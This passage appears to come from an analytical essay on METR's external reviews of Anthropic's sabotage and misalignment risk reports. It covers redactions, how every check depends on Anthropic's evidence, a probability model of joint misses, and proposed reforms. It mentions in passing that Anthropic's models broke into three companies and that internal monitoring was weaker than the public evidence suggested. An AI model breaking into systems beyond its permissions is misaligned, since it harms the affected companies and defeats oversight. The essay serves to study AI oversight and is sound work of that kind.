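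Anthropic has a serious reason for the redaction, since describing a faster way to improve models, if the company has found one, could speed up a race that many people already consider too fast. The redaction also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he defended them on both grounds.

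The withheld material matters most for the forecast. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, which may be the most alarming finding in the assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to take this finding on trust. They can at least see that the estimate of current speed is uncertain, because the published analyses are compatible with both almost no acceleration and a nearly threefold one. The team settled on a twofold acceleration partly because of evidence that it cannot show. AP (2026) summarised the result as Anthropic developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", which conveys little of this uncertainty.

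Information missing from the public risk report also affected the misalignment claim. In the unpublished material, Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In this case, a careful member of the public would have trusted the monitoring too much.

Anthropic once asked for a public assessment of its redactions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it supplied the report with and without them. METR judged the redactions by how much they covered, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any disagreement. It found them small, clearly marked and justified. When METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research in May 2026, it did not assess whether Anthropic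 was right to leave out the non-public evidence. In November it passed on Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. Outsiders therefore had less help judging the later redactions, even though there was more to judge.

METR disclosed two other problems. One was that midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion. The company may have had an innocent reason, such as the time required, but it has often cited its safety research as a reason to trust it, so people will want to know how it divides its computing power. A later assessment should begin with this check.

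The other problem was that one evaluator had been in job talks with Anthropic, and received an offer but declined it. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work, which is a decent precaution, but a reviewer can more easily correct a weak paragraph than make up for a hard question that nobody asked in an interview. One member's choices also matter a lot in a team equivalent to two and a half people.

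### The dependency map

The table lists what each check needed. Where a cell names one organisation, that organisation both supplies the item and can withdraw it. "Authority" covers permission to publish and the power to make Anthropic act.

| Check | Money | Access | Evidence | People | Tools | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's executives and board |
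| Claude's review | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | None | Anthropic | None |
| METR's October review | METR's donors | Anthropic | Anthropic: one internal document | METR | METR; AI companies lend models and can withdraw them | Anthropic could veto or redact; METR could not compel anything |
| METR's November review and acceleration assessment | METR's donors | Anthropic | Anthropic: internal data and interviews; it could decline requests | METR; Anthropic can hire them away | METR; Anthropic gave free tokens and can stop | METR controlled its conclusions; Anthropic could redact; METR could not compel anything |
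| Press and commentators | Readers, advertisers and donors | None | Anthropic and METR; Anthropic can withhold it | Their own | Their own | None |

Much of the public argument about METR concerns its donors and friendships. Those criticisms have some basis, but money is the least circular column for this stack because METR's funding comes from outside Anthropic. The evidence column is far more circular, because the evidence in every row, including the bottom one, traces back to Anthropic.

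A smaller problem, in the tools column, is that METR probably used Claude to help analyse data on how much Claude speeds up research. People can check a statistical analysis, so this is unlikely to have changed the result.

The authority column may have improved slightly. Signal and Syntax (2026) reports that in April Anthropic changed its safety policy to give its independent governance body a bigger role in external review. That could help a reviewer in a dispute with the executives. But Anthropic wrote the policy and has already revised it several times.

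Anthropic announced better terms on October 15, too late for the October review. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR employees now have access comparable to an employee's and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. METR can now publish an unfavorable verdict without Anthropic's approval. But Anthropic keeps the right to redact, and the November assessment shows how much supporting evidence redaction can remove. The new terms would change the authority cell in the table and widen the access cell, but Anthropic would still supply both the access and the evidence.

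Anthropic is also working with Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Hugging Face would be an interesting choice because its own security team noticed an AI break-in. Each of the three would add a row to the map with Anthropic listed in the evidence column.

### Running the numbers

Applying the joint-miss formula to the misalignment claim requires assuming every input. Suppose there is a serious problem, and Anthropic's own assessment would miss it 40% of the time, Claude's review 60% and METR's October review 50%. These rates are higher than in the earlier example because METR doubted the company's methods and had only a document to work from. If the checks were independent, all three would miss the problem 12% of the time.

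The common cause is that Anthropic's records lack the crucial evidence. Its probability, c, is 0.05 in the low case, 0.15 in the middle case and 0.35 in the high case. The last two columns each add a fourth check that misses half of all problems. In one column this check uses the same internal report, and in the other it uses evidence from elsewhere and fails independently.

| Assumed c | Anthropic and Claude both miss | All three miss | With another reader of the same report | With a check that has separate evidence |
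|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.253 | 0.146 | 0.095 | 0.073 |
| 0.15 | 0.282 | 0.204 | 0.172 | 0.102 |
| 0.35 | 0.369 | 0.354 | 0.351 | 0.177 |

If one in ten such models had a serious hidden problem, three favourable reports would reduce the chance of one from 10% to 1.6%, 2.2% or 3.8%.

Some conclusions hold in every row. The three checks together miss more than the 12% of problems they would miss if they were independent. METR's review helps, and separate evidence helps more than another equally good reader of the same report. The remaining chance of a problem is well above 1%, which is uncomfortably high if the problem is a catastrophe. That last conclusion depends heavily on the starting estimate of one in ten. A starting estimate of one in a hundred would leave a chance of about 0.4% or less.

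METR's review cuts the joint miss by 42% in the low case but by only 4% in the high case, so people who disagree about whether METR is a meaningful check may be disagreeing about c without saying so.

Anthropic overlooked the classifier gap for eleven months and its models' break-ins at three companies for several months, which is some evidence on c. These two failures make the low case harder to defend, but they don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many problems Anthropic recorded properly. The high case seems too pessimistic for the acceleration assessment, in which METR had internal data and could question staff. Deeper access can lower c itself, because an evaluator may find something in the data that is missing from the report. Anthropic can decline requests, which limits this benefit.

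### Two readings of METR's criticism

METR's supporters can reasonably say that dependence did not silence it. An evaluator that cared only about keeping its access would not have called its host's evidence "far from adequate", objected to a sentence in the public report, or disclosed that the company had dropped a check. Bot Mutiny notes that METR criticised redactions even though it recognised that doing so could affect its future access. Anthropic also behaved well in October. It could have stopped the review but didn't, and it did not block a very unflattering phrase.

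Sceptics can answer that the public sees only the reviews that survive. If Anthropic had vetoed one, outsiders might not have known. The published reviews can also understate how much Anthropic and its reviewers disagreed. In the 2025 pilot, an earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three and nine. Much of this drop came from the process working properly, since Anthropic fixed some of the faults. METR disclosed the numbers, and every evaluator should do the same, because a reader who sees only the final version may think the company's first attempt was better than it was.

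Both readings are partly right. The criticism is good evidence that METR reports what it thinks of Anthropic's reasoning. Readers can learn much less from it about evidence METR never received, and missing evidence can lead even an honest evaluator to the wrong conclusion. Readers can therefore put a fair amount of trust in METR's account of what it saw and still doubt that the risk was low.

METR's agreement in October will also go out of date quickly. It relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving those capabilities about twice as fast as before. The risk report covered models up to July 15. By early December, nearly five months later, the company may have made as much progress as it used to make in nine. METR's argument could still hold for newer models, but someone would have to check it again much sooner than an annual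 audit would.

### The changes that would add most

These changes are in order of how much assurance they would probably add.

1. **Evidence that Anthropic does not select.** METR could draw samples from complete copies of the company's logs that an outsider holds, and use customers' logs and victims' reports for events that Anthropic never recorded. In the middle case, a check with separate evidence halves the joint miss from 0.204 to 0.102, and no other change in the table comes close.

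2. **A neutral referee for redactions.** Someone with a security clearance and no job at Anthropic or METR could apply the four criteria from 2025. The referee could begin with the November assessment, and in particular with the bottleneck analysis. It should be possible to publish a conclusion about whether progress will slow without explaining how to speed it up. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. That would get the full report to someone with legal authority, but a referee would probably be quicker and less political. This change ranks below separate evidence because a referee can reveal only what METR already found.

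3. **An outside review of the chemical and biological section.** METR did not cover it, and it contains the failure that Anthropic took longest to notice. SecureBio has the expertise. If nobody outside has reviewed the section yet, the first review would add more than another review of a section that METR has already examined.

4. **Signed answers that the public can read.** In 2025, METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on. METR could not publish the answers to the checklist. Publishing them would make it harder for Anthropic to leave something out quietly, and a materially false answer about catastrophic risk could break California law.

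5. **A second team for the acceleration data.** METR's own staff did not all agree, and reasonable choices moved the benchmark estimate from 1.1 to 2.9. Another evaluator with the same data and its own methods could show how much of the final judgement belongs to METR. It would still depend on Anthropic for the data, which is why it comes last, but Anthropic could arrange it within weeks.
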